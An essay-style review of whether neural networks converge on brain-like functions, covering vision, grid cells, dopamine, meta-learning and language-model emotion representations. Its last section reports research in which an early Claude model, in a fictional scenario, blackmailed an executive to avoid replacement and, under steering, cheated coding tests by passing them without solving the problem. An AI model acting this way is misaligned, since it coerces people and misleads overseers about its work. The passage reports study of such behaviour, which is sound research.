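One approach is to test whether a network also fails to predict what it should not. A good model of V1, for example, should match V1 better than it matches areas that represent whole objects. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) tested this with 47 models and brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 short videos. On the usual measures, several quite different models tied for first place in most visual areas. With fitted weights, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

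The team then used each area of one person's brain to predict every visual area of another's. Each area had a characteristic pattern of high and low scores, which was very consistent between people. No model reproduced these patterns as well as another human brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest overall scores, reproduced them poorly for most areas.

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, used neurons to predict a network's units, reversing the usual direction of prediction. If a network and a brain area represent the same things, the neurons should predict the units as well as the units predict the neurons. If a brain area represented only shape, and a network represented both shape and background texture, the network could predict the brain area perfectly, but the brain area could not predict the network's texture units.

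The study's images showed ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 1,320 were natural or realistic and 300 were outlines, drawings or other stylised versions. The networks explained about half of the variation in activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), but IT activity could not predict the activity of many network units. When two monkeys were compared, each one's brain activity predicted the other's equally well, so recording too few neurons does not by itself explain the asymmetry. The units that IT did predict were also better at predicting behaviour. Some of the other units may still resemble neurons outside IT, which the study didn't record.

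These findings suggest that asking whether a whole network is brain-like is too crude. A network may share some functions with IT and have others that IT lacks. If so, premise 2 has to be about the shared units.

Defenders of the comparison have developed a stricter test. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose using the strictest kind of mapping that still matches one animal's brain to another's, and applying it in both directions. No two brains are identical, and even the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ by a factor of two. Requiring every unit to match one neuron would therefore exclude other members of the same species, while a very flexible mapping would make different brain areas look alike.

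In tests on mice, people and simulated networks, Thobani and colleagues found that a mapping could predict activity accurately and still be strict enough to tell brain areas apart if it accounted for the nonlinear step that turns a neuron's inputs into its firing rate. With this method, they found new support for networks whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. But designers have to add that feature, so the improved match depends partly on imposed structure.

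### Controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). In ordinary photographs, the features a system could use tend to occur together. An elephant's shape appears with an elephant's skin, so a network that relies on skin can predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers should instead vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do. They cite many experiments of this kind in which networks behave unlike people.

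In the best-known of these experiments, from 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which one object had the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, chose it only 22.1% of the time. This difference could not be seen from the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

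But networks can learn to rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in a set of images with those of randomly chosen paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture about 81% of the time. In 2023, a Google network with 22 billion weights reached 87% after training on a far larger collection of images. The preference for texture therefore resulted from particular training conditions, though the same may be true of the preference for shape.

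Defenders also reply that neural networks are a way of expressing hypotheses about vision rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network is a reason to build a better one. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) presents the approach as a long-term programme of this kind. The reply is a reasonable defence of the research method, but it is less useful for the convergence argument, which is about networks that already exist.

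A stronger reply is that networks can predict the effects of new images. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* describes how researchers have used them to design artificial pictures that make chosen neurons fire more strongly than any natural picture does. This would be surprising if the networks only exploited features that happen to occur together in photographs. Still, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered images to emphasise the features that models associate with a neuron. Their paper, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, reports differences between models and brains that were not apparent from the models' high prediction scores.

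Another test uses *metamers*, physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart, such as pure yellow light and the mixture of red and green light that looks yellow on a screen. In 2023, Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues created metamers for neural networks. They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound did. The network then gave both the same label.

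If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should also have been able to recognise the artificial stimuli, or metamers. But they often couldn't recognise those generated from a network's late layers, many of which looked or sounded like noise to them. Other networks often couldn't recognise them either, so each network apparently ignored its own set of differences. Training networks to resist small, misleading changes to their inputs made the metamers easier for people to recognise. But how recognisable a network's metamers were had little to do with how well it predicted brain activity.

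Such strange stimuli are a fair test even if neither brains nor networks developed to process them, because systems that share a function should respond alike across its stated range. Few people would describe object recognition in a way that allows noise to count as a cat. Researchers can also choose less extreme images for which competing models make different predictions. Kriegeskorte Lab's announcement *New Publication* (August 2026) describes a review of these "controversial stimuli", which can distinguish between models that fit existing data equally well.

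### Units for faces and numbers

Some claims of convergence concern a single function rather than the whole visual system. People have brain areas that respond much more to faces than to other objects, and damage to these areas can leave a person unable to recognise familiar faces but still able to recognise objects. In *Brain-like Functional Specialization Emerges Spontaneously in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues investigated why the brain separates face recognition from object recognition.

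Researchers trained a network to identify people's faces and categorise objects, without building in separate parts for each task. They then removed the units that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on both. In the later layers, removing units important for faces mainly impaired face recognition, and removing those important for objects mainly impaired object recognition. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. The two tasks therefore seem to need different features, which would explain why a system that performs both develops separate parts for them.

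This is some of the better evidence for convergence in vision, because researchers removed units from the network and the resulting failures resembled those of people with brain damage. However, the designers chose both tasks and supplied the labels. The team also found some separation for other categories, so the pressure to specialise may not be specific to faces.

The evidence for number units is less convincing. Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder reported in 2019 that a network trained to name objects contained units that responded most to a particular number of dots and progressively less to numbers further away, much like neurons in monkeys. These made up 3,601 of the 37,632 units in its final layer, or 9.6%. Nobody had trained the network to count, so a sense of number seemed to have emerged from learning to name objects.

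Two years later, Gwangsu Kim, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues found similar units in a network with random weights. They traced these units to simpler ones in an earlier layer, some of which became more active as the number of dots increased and others less active. An invented example shows how adding two such responses can produce a preference for three dots:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
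| Unit whose activity rises | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit whose activity falls | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

A layer with thousands of random combinations is likely to contain some that respond most strongly to other numbers. In the same year, Seungdae Baek, Paik and colleagues reported that untrained networks contained face-selective units, as well as units that responded most strongly to other objects.

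Basic number and face selectivity is present in the network before training, so training cannot have produced it. Premise 3 is therefore false for this selectivity if the "similar problem" is supposed to be learning to recognise objects. The selectivity comes from random weights within an architecture that people chose, so it is a form of imposed structure, even though no designer intended it. This finding may also undermine premise 1, because if any layered visual system produces number units from random connections, animals might have them without natural selection having favoured them.

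Kim and colleagues suggest that random wiring might explain how some newborn animals can distinguish between numbers of objects without having learned to. On this view, brains and networks both have number units because of how their connections are arranged, rather than because both had to solve the same problem.

An untrained network's units may also do nothing for the network. Both of Paik's teams showed that the units carried enough information to compare numbers or detect faces, but the networks had no task in which to use it. By contrast, the separation Dobs and colleagues found cannot exist before training, because they measured it by the loss of abilities that an untrained network doesn't have. To make a similar case for number units, researchers would have to show that training strengthens them and that removing them makes the network worse at naming objects.

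## Structure put in by the designers

The architecture gave untrained networks their number units, but designers also make other choices before and after training. Any of their choices could explain why a network resembles a brain, so premise 4 of the convergence argument, that the designers did not put the function in, has to hold for each one.

### Where a function can get in

| Choice | What the designers decide | How a brain-like feature could result |
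|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the units connect | A network that applies the same weights all over an image detects a pattern wherever it appears |
| Objective | What lowers the loss | A penalty on total activity leaves few units active at once |
| Coding of the targets | The form of the correct answers | A network has to output the activity of simulated brain cells, and its other units come to suit them |
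| Constraints | Which values activity or weights can take | Units that cannot go below zero behave more like neurons' firing rates |
| Search over settings | Which sizes, learning rates and so on to try | The team keeps adjusting the settings until the units look right |
| Reporting | Which trained networks to publish | Readers see only the network that resembled a brain |

Researchers can make networks seem brain-like by trying many settings and reporting only the runs that match, even if nothing in any single network favours a match. Suppose 5% of training runs happen to produce a unit that resembles a certain brain cell. A team that trains one network with each of 50 combinations of settings then has a 92% chance of finding at least one such unit (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the team reports only that run, readers may think the task made the unit likely.

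Few of these choices guarantee a function, so whether the designers "put it in" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. A more useful question is whether their choices would have produced the function even if the network had been trained on a different problem. If so, the problem doesn't explain the function. Designers also choose the problem, but that choice doesn't count as imposed structure, because convergence is supposed to be a response to a problem.

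### Grid cells and path integration

The best-documented dispute about imposed structure concerns grid cells. Each grid cell fires at places that form a triangular lattice, which researchers usually call hexagonal because each place has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, where *place cells* each fire at one or a few places.

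Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another. Dorrell and Whittington note in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) that a rodent has only a handful of modules, each with a different spacing.

The usual explanation for grid cells is *path integration*, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. An animal that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north can work out that home is 5 metres away, even in the dark.

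A one-dimensional example shows why modules would help. A corridor has 60 places, numbered from 0, and three rings of 3, 4 and 5 cells track position along it. One cell in each ring is active, and each step forward moves the activity on by one cell. At place 17, the active cells are numbers 2, 1 and 2, the remainders after dividing 17 by 3, 4 and 5. One step later they are 0, 2 and 3. Every place has its own combination, so 12 cells can distinguish places that would otherwise need 60 place cells. The rule for taking a step is also the same at every place.

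Dorrell and Whittington support the link with a study in which removing one type of receptor from this part of the brain disrupted grid cells in mice, left other spatial cells intact, and made the animals worse at path integration. A reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* objected that grid cells might reflect the result of path integration instead of performing it. Either way, premise 1 is more plausible for path integration than for most cognitive functions, since an animal that loses track of its position may not get home.

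### The first networks with grid-like units

In 2018, two teams reported grid-like units in networks that had learned to path-integrate. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to output a simulated animal's coordinates from its movements. Some units became active at regularly spaced places, but these places formed square lattices in square rooms. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Ben Sorscher, Gabriel Mel and colleagues, 2019) notes that the lattices were hexagonal in triangular rooms.

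Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a larger network to output the activity of simulated place cells. They reported hexagonal patterns in a layer just before the output and concluded that such patterns emerge in a generic network trained to path-integrate.

Researchers measure such patterns with a *grid score*. They map where a unit is active, compare the map with shifted copies of itself to bring out any repetition, and then rotate the result. A triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60° or 120°, but not after one of 30°, 90° or 150°. If c is the correlation after each rotation, then

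grid score = (c₆₀ + c₁₂₀) / 2 − (c₃₀ + c₉₀ + c₁₅₀) / 3

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that the units in Banino's network had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise. When the simulated animal walked beyond where a wall had been during training, most units' activity stayed constant instead of tracking its position. Banino's 2018 results were therefore weak evidence even for premise 2, that the network has the function too.

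### How the targets shape the units

Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagonal units from a simpler network. They also explained which choices mattered, by comparing three architectures under different conditions:

| Simulated place cells | Constraint | Pattern in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bump of activity around one place | None | Square |
| Bump with a surrounding ring of inhibition | None | Irregular |
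| Bump with a surrounding ring of inhibition | No negative activity or weights | Hexagonal |

All three architectures gave the same results, although one received no information about movement and did not path-integrate. Sorscher and colleagues explain this by the fact that all three have to reproduce the activity of the place cells through a single layer of weights, using as little activity as possible.

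Their theory treats a map of activity as a sum of waves. A unit contributes most if its own activity follows the wave that is strongest in the targets. In one dimension, take a bump of width 1, and then subtract from it a wider bump of width 2 with the same total. The strength of a wave with frequency k is

- e^(−k²/2) for the plain bump
- e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²) for the bump with a surround

| Frequency k | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
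|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bump | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Bump with surround | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The plain bump is strongest at k = 0, which is a uniform level with no pattern. The surround removes that level, so the strongest component is a wave with a frequency near 1. Doubling both widths would halve this frequency and double the spacing between the wave's peaks. The designers' choice of target thus determines whether a regular pattern is favoured and what its spacing is.

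In two dimensions, waves with the favoured spacing can run in any direction, and many mixtures of them work equally well, which produces irregular patterns. Ruling out negative activity favours three waves at 60° to one another, whose crests meet in a triangular lattice. The plain bump can still produce square patterns in a small square room, because only certain waves fit between the walls.

### A sweep of 11,000 networks

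Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often networks develop grid cells when they learn path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the form of the targets, the training procedure and other settings. They focused on settings close to those that had already produced grid-like units, which should have made such units easier to find.

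Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated room 2.2 metres across. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8. Fewer than 10% of the networks that learned to track position passed this test.

The results depended heavily on how the targets were coded. Networks trained to output coordinates, distances and angles, or plain bumps did not develop grid cells. Grid-like units appeared with a bump and surround called a *difference of softmaxes*, which scales the narrow and wide bumps to have the same total across all the simulated place cells. Earlier papers had described bumps of equal height, but their code used equal totals. In the one-dimensional example above, equal heights would make the uniform level strongest again, and Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids with such bumps.

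Even the networks that developed grid cells differed from brains. Each had only one grid module, and the width of the target bumps set the spacing of its grid. When the simulated place cells had several firing places of various sizes, as many real ones do, the networks tracked position just as well but developed no grid cells.

The important result is that thousands of networks learned path integration without grid cells. The 10% figure depends on which targets the sweep included, so it is not the probability that path integration produces grid cells. The figure would have been much higher if the sweep had used only the most favourable targets, and zero if it had used only coordinates.

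### The reply and what each side holds responsible

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that the sweep agreed with their theory, because the theory predicted no grids in many of the networks that failed to form them. They reported that hexagonal units appeared in close to 100% of networks when the targets had a suitable surround and the units' activity could not be negative. They also alleged that the sweep had normalised some of the targets incorrectly.

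Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that they had objected to earlier papers crediting path integration with a pattern that came from the targets, never to fine-tuning itself. They also disputed the recipe's reliability. The reply they were answering had varied the width of the target bumps only from 11 to 13 centimetres. When they tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres in networks of the same size, the appearance of grid-like units again depended closely on the width.

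The two sides' positions can be set out as follows:

| | Sorscher and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the hexagonal pattern? | Encoding position with surround targets and no negative activity | The surround, which puts a regular spacing into the targets |
| How reliable is it? | Nearly always works when the theory's conditions hold | Works in a narrow range, and not always there |
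| Are the conditions biological? | Yes, they are simple and plausible | No, real place cells are more varied and lack the surround |
| What does path integration contribute? | It is the problem that the circuits solve | Nothing that explains the pattern |

They largely agree about which choices matter in these networks. Sorscher's own comparison included a network that developed hexagonal units without path-integrating, so path integration was not necessary for the pattern. The sweep showed that it was not sufficient either. Networks therefore do not develop grid cells simply because they learn to path-integrate.

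The critics have the stronger case on whether the surround was a reasonable assumption about biology. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington also see no evidence for the necessary kind of place cell. They are less worried about the narrow range of settings, because a brain could have the right ones.

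A good match with recordings doesn't settle the dispute. In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues found that networks trained with surround targets predicted activity in mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as other mice's activity did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the networks' activity varies in many independent ways, which makes it easier to fit a map from that activity to the recordings.

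### What remains of the grid-cell claim

Path integration does seem to explain why the lattices of grid cells share an orientation, though not why they are hexagonal. Most models without it produce lattices at different angles, and adding it makes the lattices line up into a module, as they do in the brain. This makes sense if a step in a given direction has to shift the activity in the same way everywhere.

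Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes for position under different conditions. In all cases, activity could not be negative and its overall size was fixed. With plenty of neurons, place cells were best whether or not the code had to support path integration. With few neurons, the result depended on two further conditions:

| How the objective rewards telling places apart | Without path integration | With path integration |
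|---|---|---|
| It keeps rewarding greater separation, even between places already easy to distinguish | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| It stops rewarding separation once two places are easy to distinguish | Cells with several irregular firing places | Several modules of grid cells |

Only the combination in the bottom right resembles the brain. Such an objective favours codes that, like the three rings in the corridor, give each place its own combination of active cells. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), by Dorrell and colleagues, used it to obtain 64 units, each belonging to one of three modules. Schaeffer and colleagues later obtained several modules in a network that wasn't trained to imitate place cells, though they needed several specially chosen objectives and constraints.

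This is better evidence for convergence than the earlier networks, because no training target contains a lattice. But researchers already knew what they were looking for, and spent more than a decade trying different training objectives. Recent networks still rely on added conditions. For example, *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) obtains hexagonal patterns with an objective that favors mapping equal distances in space to equal distances in the network's activity.

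*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trains a network to predict the next sensory observation, without position targets, and both grid-like and place-like units appear. The study ran 1,000 combinations of three settings, including noise and the amount of missing sensory input. This tests robustness to those settings but not to other design choices. Each combination had only one random starting point, so an individual failure could be due to either the settings or chance.

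Premise 2 also has a serious problem. Dorrell and Whittington report that standard recurrent networks path-integrate mainly with units whose activity forms parallel bands, and can do so without their grid cells. In mice, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration. The networks' grid cells therefore have the right pattern but fail the third condition for a shared function, that the same intervention should have the same effect in both systems.

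The models were developed to explain grids on flat surfaces, so three-dimensional space is a harder test. Most of them predict regular lattices there too, but recordings from animals show grid cells firing at irregularly scattered places. At most, the evidence shows that a grid code is a good solution for path integration on a flat surface when neurons are scarce and the code has to distinguish many places. That makes convergence possible, but no network has yet reproduced both the pattern and the role of grid cells in the brain.

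### Borrowing from the visual cortex

With grid cells, the designers' choices favoured a known pattern without copying a brain circuit. The design of image networks draws more directly on neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel found *simple cells*, which respond to an edge at a particular angle and position, and *complex cells*, which respond to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a small region. They proposed that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different positions.

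In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this idea into a network called the neocognitron. It alternated layers of S-cells, which detected patterns, with layers of C-cells, which tolerated changes in position. The names refer to simple and complex cells. Later in the decade, Yann LeCun and colleagues used gradient descent to train a related network to read handwritten digits. AlexNet belongs to the same family.

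The central operation in these networks is *convolution*, which applies one small set of weights at every position in an image:

output at p = f(Σ_d w_d · x_(p+d) + b)

Here x_(p+d) is the brightness of the pixel offset by d from position p. The weights w_d don't depend on p, so a filter that detects edges in one corner of the image detects them everywhere else too. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels needs nine weights, whatever the size of the image. Learning a separate filter at each of 10,000 positions would require 90,000 weights.

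A convolutional network detects the same feature all over an image because its designers built it to, and much of its tolerance to changes in position is built in too. But training determines what the feature is. The nine weights in a 3×3 filter could end up detecting an edge, a spot or nothing recognisable. A match between learned edge filters and simple cells is therefore still informative, even though Hubel and Wiesel's work inspired the network's design.

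Sparse coding supports this distinction because it produced edge filters from separate image patches without a convolutional network. If a feature appears both with and without the borrowed design, the design probably does not fully explain it.

### Reward prediction and dopamine

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has a similar history. Its starting point was the study of conditioning. Animals learn little about a new signal if another signal already predicts the reward, so Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that learning depends on surprise. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to predictions that change from moment to moment. The resulting method, *temporal-difference learning*, calculates an error

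δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward that the system expects, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The system raises its expectation if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative.

Suppose a bell sounds at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. With γ = 1, the errors are:

| Situation | At the bell | When juice is due |
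|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, juice fails to arrive | 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and their activity dipped if the juice didn't come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the match in 1997.

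This was an important discovery about the brain, because the conditioning experiments had not revealed which neurons, if any, carried such an error. But Sutton and Barto's method partly described how animals learn, and dopamine neurons help to produce that learning. The discovery therefore confirmed their description, rather than showing that engineering and evolution had converged independently on the same method.

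In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that adjusted its assessment of a position towards its assessment of later positions, much as temporal-difference learning does. He apparently reached this idea more independently of animal research, by drawing on work on computer chess.

A later addition to the method, *distributional reinforcement learning*, is a clearer case. Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts the average reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos showed that programs could play video games better if they learned the whole range of possible rewards. One way to do this is to use many predictors, some learning more from good surprises and others more from bad ones.

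Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor settles at the value V where its upward and downward adjustments balance:

a₊(10 − V) = a₋V

The predictor's learning rate is a₊ when a reward is higher than it predicted and a₋ when a reward is lower. If the two rates are equal, V is 5. If a₊ is three times a₋, V is 7.5, and if a₋ is three times a₊, V is 2.5. A reward of 5 would therefore be below the optimistic predictor's prediction and above the pessimistic one's.

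In 2020 Dabney and colleagues found this kind of variation among dopamine neurons in mice. The same reward made some neurons more active than usual and others less active, and a neuron's relative sensitivity to good and bad surprises helped predict which way it responded.

The engineers added this feature because it improved performance in games, not because they had seen it in dopamine neurons. The match is therefore evidence that the feature is useful for learning from uncertain rewards. But premise 4 is false because the engineers built the feature into the programs, so any convergence with evolution here came from engineering rather than from training a network.

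### When training produces the learning procedure

A network can also develop a learning procedure that its designers did not write. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), for example, Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many related tasks, using a standard reinforcement-learning method to adjust its weights. At each step the network also received its previous action and reward as inputs.

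One such task is choosing between two levers that give rewards with different probabilities. The probabilities change from one episode to the next, so always preferring the same lever doesn't work. The researchers froze the network's weights after training, but in a new episode it still tried both levers and came to favour the better one. With its weights fixed, it must have been learning through its activity, which carried information from one choice to the next.

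The network's new learning procedure also differed from the one used to train it. Suppose that in a game, option A usually leads to room 1 and option B to room 2, but each occasionally leads to the other. A player chooses A, ends up in room 2, and finds a reward there. A simple learner chooses A again because it was rewarded. A learner that takes account of how the game works switches to B, which is more likely to lead back to room 2. The method that adjusted the network's weights worked like the first learner, but the trained network behaved like the second.

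Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training a circuit that can then learn quickly by itself. Units in their network carried information about recent choices, rewards and values, as neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex do.

The designers gave the network a memory, included recent rewards in its input and chose tasks that kept changing. These choices made fast learning possible and useful, but they did not specify how it should work. The training did not involve human writing either, so premise 5 holds. In the grid-cell networks, by contrast, the surround targets already contained the spacing of the lattice.

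Premise 2 is less certain. Thomas Akam and colleagues had pointed out in 2015 that a player with enough practice at the two-room game could make the right choices, and so appear to plan, by following memorised rules, such as switching after an unexpected journey that ends in a reward. The network clearly learned how to learn within these tasks, but its choices alone do not show that it planned as a person might.

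### Evolution builds in structure too

Defenders of convergence can reply that brains don't start from nothing either, since much of their wiring comes from the genome. If built-in structure meant that a network's abilities didn't count as learned, most of what animals learn wouldn't count either. On this view, designers give a network its starting structure as evolution does for a brain, and training corresponds to an animal's experience.

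The reply is right that imposed structure doesn't rule out convergence by itself. Whether it does depends on how much the structure explains. Suppose most networks with a certain architecture develop a function when they train on the relevant problem. The problem is probably responsible if few develop it when they train on something else, and the architecture probably is if most still do.

Premise 4 is therefore too strict. It should require only that the designers' choices would not have produced the function without the problem. Wang's network plausibly meets this requirement, since a network that always faced the same two levers could have just learned which one to pull. If the problem is path integration, the hexagonal units in Sorscher's networks do not meet it, because the same targets and constraints produced them in a network that had no movements to add up.

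The comparison with evolution also leaves out where the designers got their ideas. Evolution produced the layout of the visual cortex with nothing to copy, whereas Fukushima had Hubel and Wiesel's papers. A design that engineers copy from a brain adds no independent evidence that the problem favours it, however well it works. It adds some if they arrive at it by testing alternatives, without taking the idea from neuroscience.

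## Functions learned from human writing

Fukushima borrowed from the visual cortex by reading Hubel and Wiesel. A language model can learn something from human minds even if its designers borrow nothing, because people wrote most of its training data. Premise 5, that the network did not learn the function from the products of minds that already have it, is therefore in doubt for any function that leaves traces in writing.

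### Copying, modelling and using

Suppose a language model has to continue a story in which a frightened woman is walking home past a dark alley. It could be doing any of the following:

- *Copying an output.* The phrase "her heart pounded" often followed "dark alley" in training, so the model produces it.
- *Modelling the process behind the output.* An internal state tracks how frightened she is. The model uses it to predict that she will take the longer, well-lit street and jump at a noise.
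- *Using the process as its own.* The same state also changes what the model does when it isn't telling a story, for instance by making it check twice before deleting a user's files.

Training on prediction rewards a model for tracking a character's fear as well as for reproducing phrases about fear. Suppose a story about a frightened woman continues "she took the long way round". A model that doesn't track her fear might give those words a probability of 5%, and one that does might give them 40%. Their losses would be 4.3 and 1.3 bits. Gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces the loss, and memorized phrases won't reduce it for long, because most passages are new. But counting gloomy words might achieve most of the same reduction, so good prediction alone doesn't prove that a model tracks anyone's fear.

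A language model that learned from human examples may still have built the function, in which case premise 2 is true and premise 5 is false. The model would then be doing more than copying outputs, so it would not "only imitate" in the sense people often mean.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, give an example that is simple enough to trace. They asked 12 language models to rate how similar pairs of years are, using every year from 1525 to 2524. The larger models treated years as closer together the further they were from about 2025. Human senses have a similar property, known as the Weber–Fechner law, by which equal differences seem smaller as the quantities grow. For two years i and j on the same side of a reference year R, the distance that best fitted most models was

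d(i, j) = | log |R − i| − log |R − j| |

With R = 2025 and natural logarithms, the distance from 1915 to 2015 is log(110/10) ≈ 2.40, while the distance from 1525 to 1625 is log(500/400) ≈ 0.22. Both gaps are a century long, but the recent one is more than ten times as large on this scale. The activity of some units inside the models followed the same logarithmic curve and was lowest for years near the present.

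This pattern may come from the training text rather than from convergence on a code that evolution also found. Li and colleagues examined embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a list of numbers according to how people use the words. The years were already unevenly spaced in these models, before anyone asked for a judgement of similarity. They conclude that the training text has this structure and that the models build on it. The evidence is indirect, because an embedding model is itself a trained network and could have added some of the compression. Still, people write far more about 2015 than about 1525, so a model trained on their writing will distinguish recent years more finely even if it has nothing like a sense of time.

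### Emotion concepts in Claude

The best-known case is a study that Anthropic published in April 2026 and summarised in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. The researchers started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and looked for a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to each. The procedure is laid out in full by Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*:

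1. Claude wrote 12 stories for every combination of the 171 emotions and 100 topics, making 205,200 in all.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model. They averaged its activity in a layer about two-thirds of the way through, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the average over all the emotions.
4. They removed the main directions in which activity varied across emotionally neutral dialogues.

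The result for each emotion is a list of numbers called an *emotion vector*. If a unit's activity averages 5 in stories about fear and 3 in all the stories, its entry in the "afraid" vector is 2 before the last step.

Similar emotions have similar vectors. The vectors differ most along a direction that accounts for about 27% of their variation and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of *valence*, or how pleasant an emotion is. The next direction accounts for about 14% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of *arousal*, or how intense and activated an emotion is. Psychologists have long arranged human emotions on these two axes.

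There is good reason to think that this arrangement came from the text. As Hollowell recounts, Charles Osgood and colleagues found similar axes in people's judgements of word meanings in 1957, and later researchers recovered human ratings of emotion from simple statistics of how words are used. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had been through pretraining only. Its two main axes accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variation, so nobody has to train a model as an assistant to get this geometry. Hollowell also examined the token embeddings, the fixed numbers with which each token enters the network before any layer has combined it with its context:

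| Correlation with human ratings | Token embeddings | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Much of the pleasant–unpleasant axis is therefore present before the network has processed any sentences. Arousal appears only after many layers, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated, because the result depended on using all 171 emotions and a late layer.

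van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found a valence axis in two smaller models, with peak correlations of 0.83 and 0.76. In one model it was strong in early layers and then faded, while in the other it was absent until about halfway through. Arousal depended on who had written the stories. Its correlation reached 0.45 with stories written by one of the models but never exceeded 0.21 with the other's. Some of the likeness to human emotion may thus lie in the stories that researchers use to look for it, which would make that part projection.

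### Steering with emotion vectors

A model that only stored how people use emotion words would have much the same geometry, so how the vectors behave is more important evidence. In one test, a user said they had taken a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers changed only the size of the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although the prompt contained no frightened character and no new emotional words.

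Anthropic then used *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's activity, or subtracts it, as the model runs. In one scenario the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads emails showing that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Moderate amounts of "anger" also raised the rate, but with large amounts the model revealed the affair to the whole company, losing its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common. According to Anthropic, the released version rarely behaves this way.

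Steering had similar effects on programming tasks with impossible requirements. Adding "desperate" made the model more likely to cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and adding "calm" made it less likely. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, and the model's text was full of outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes remained composed.

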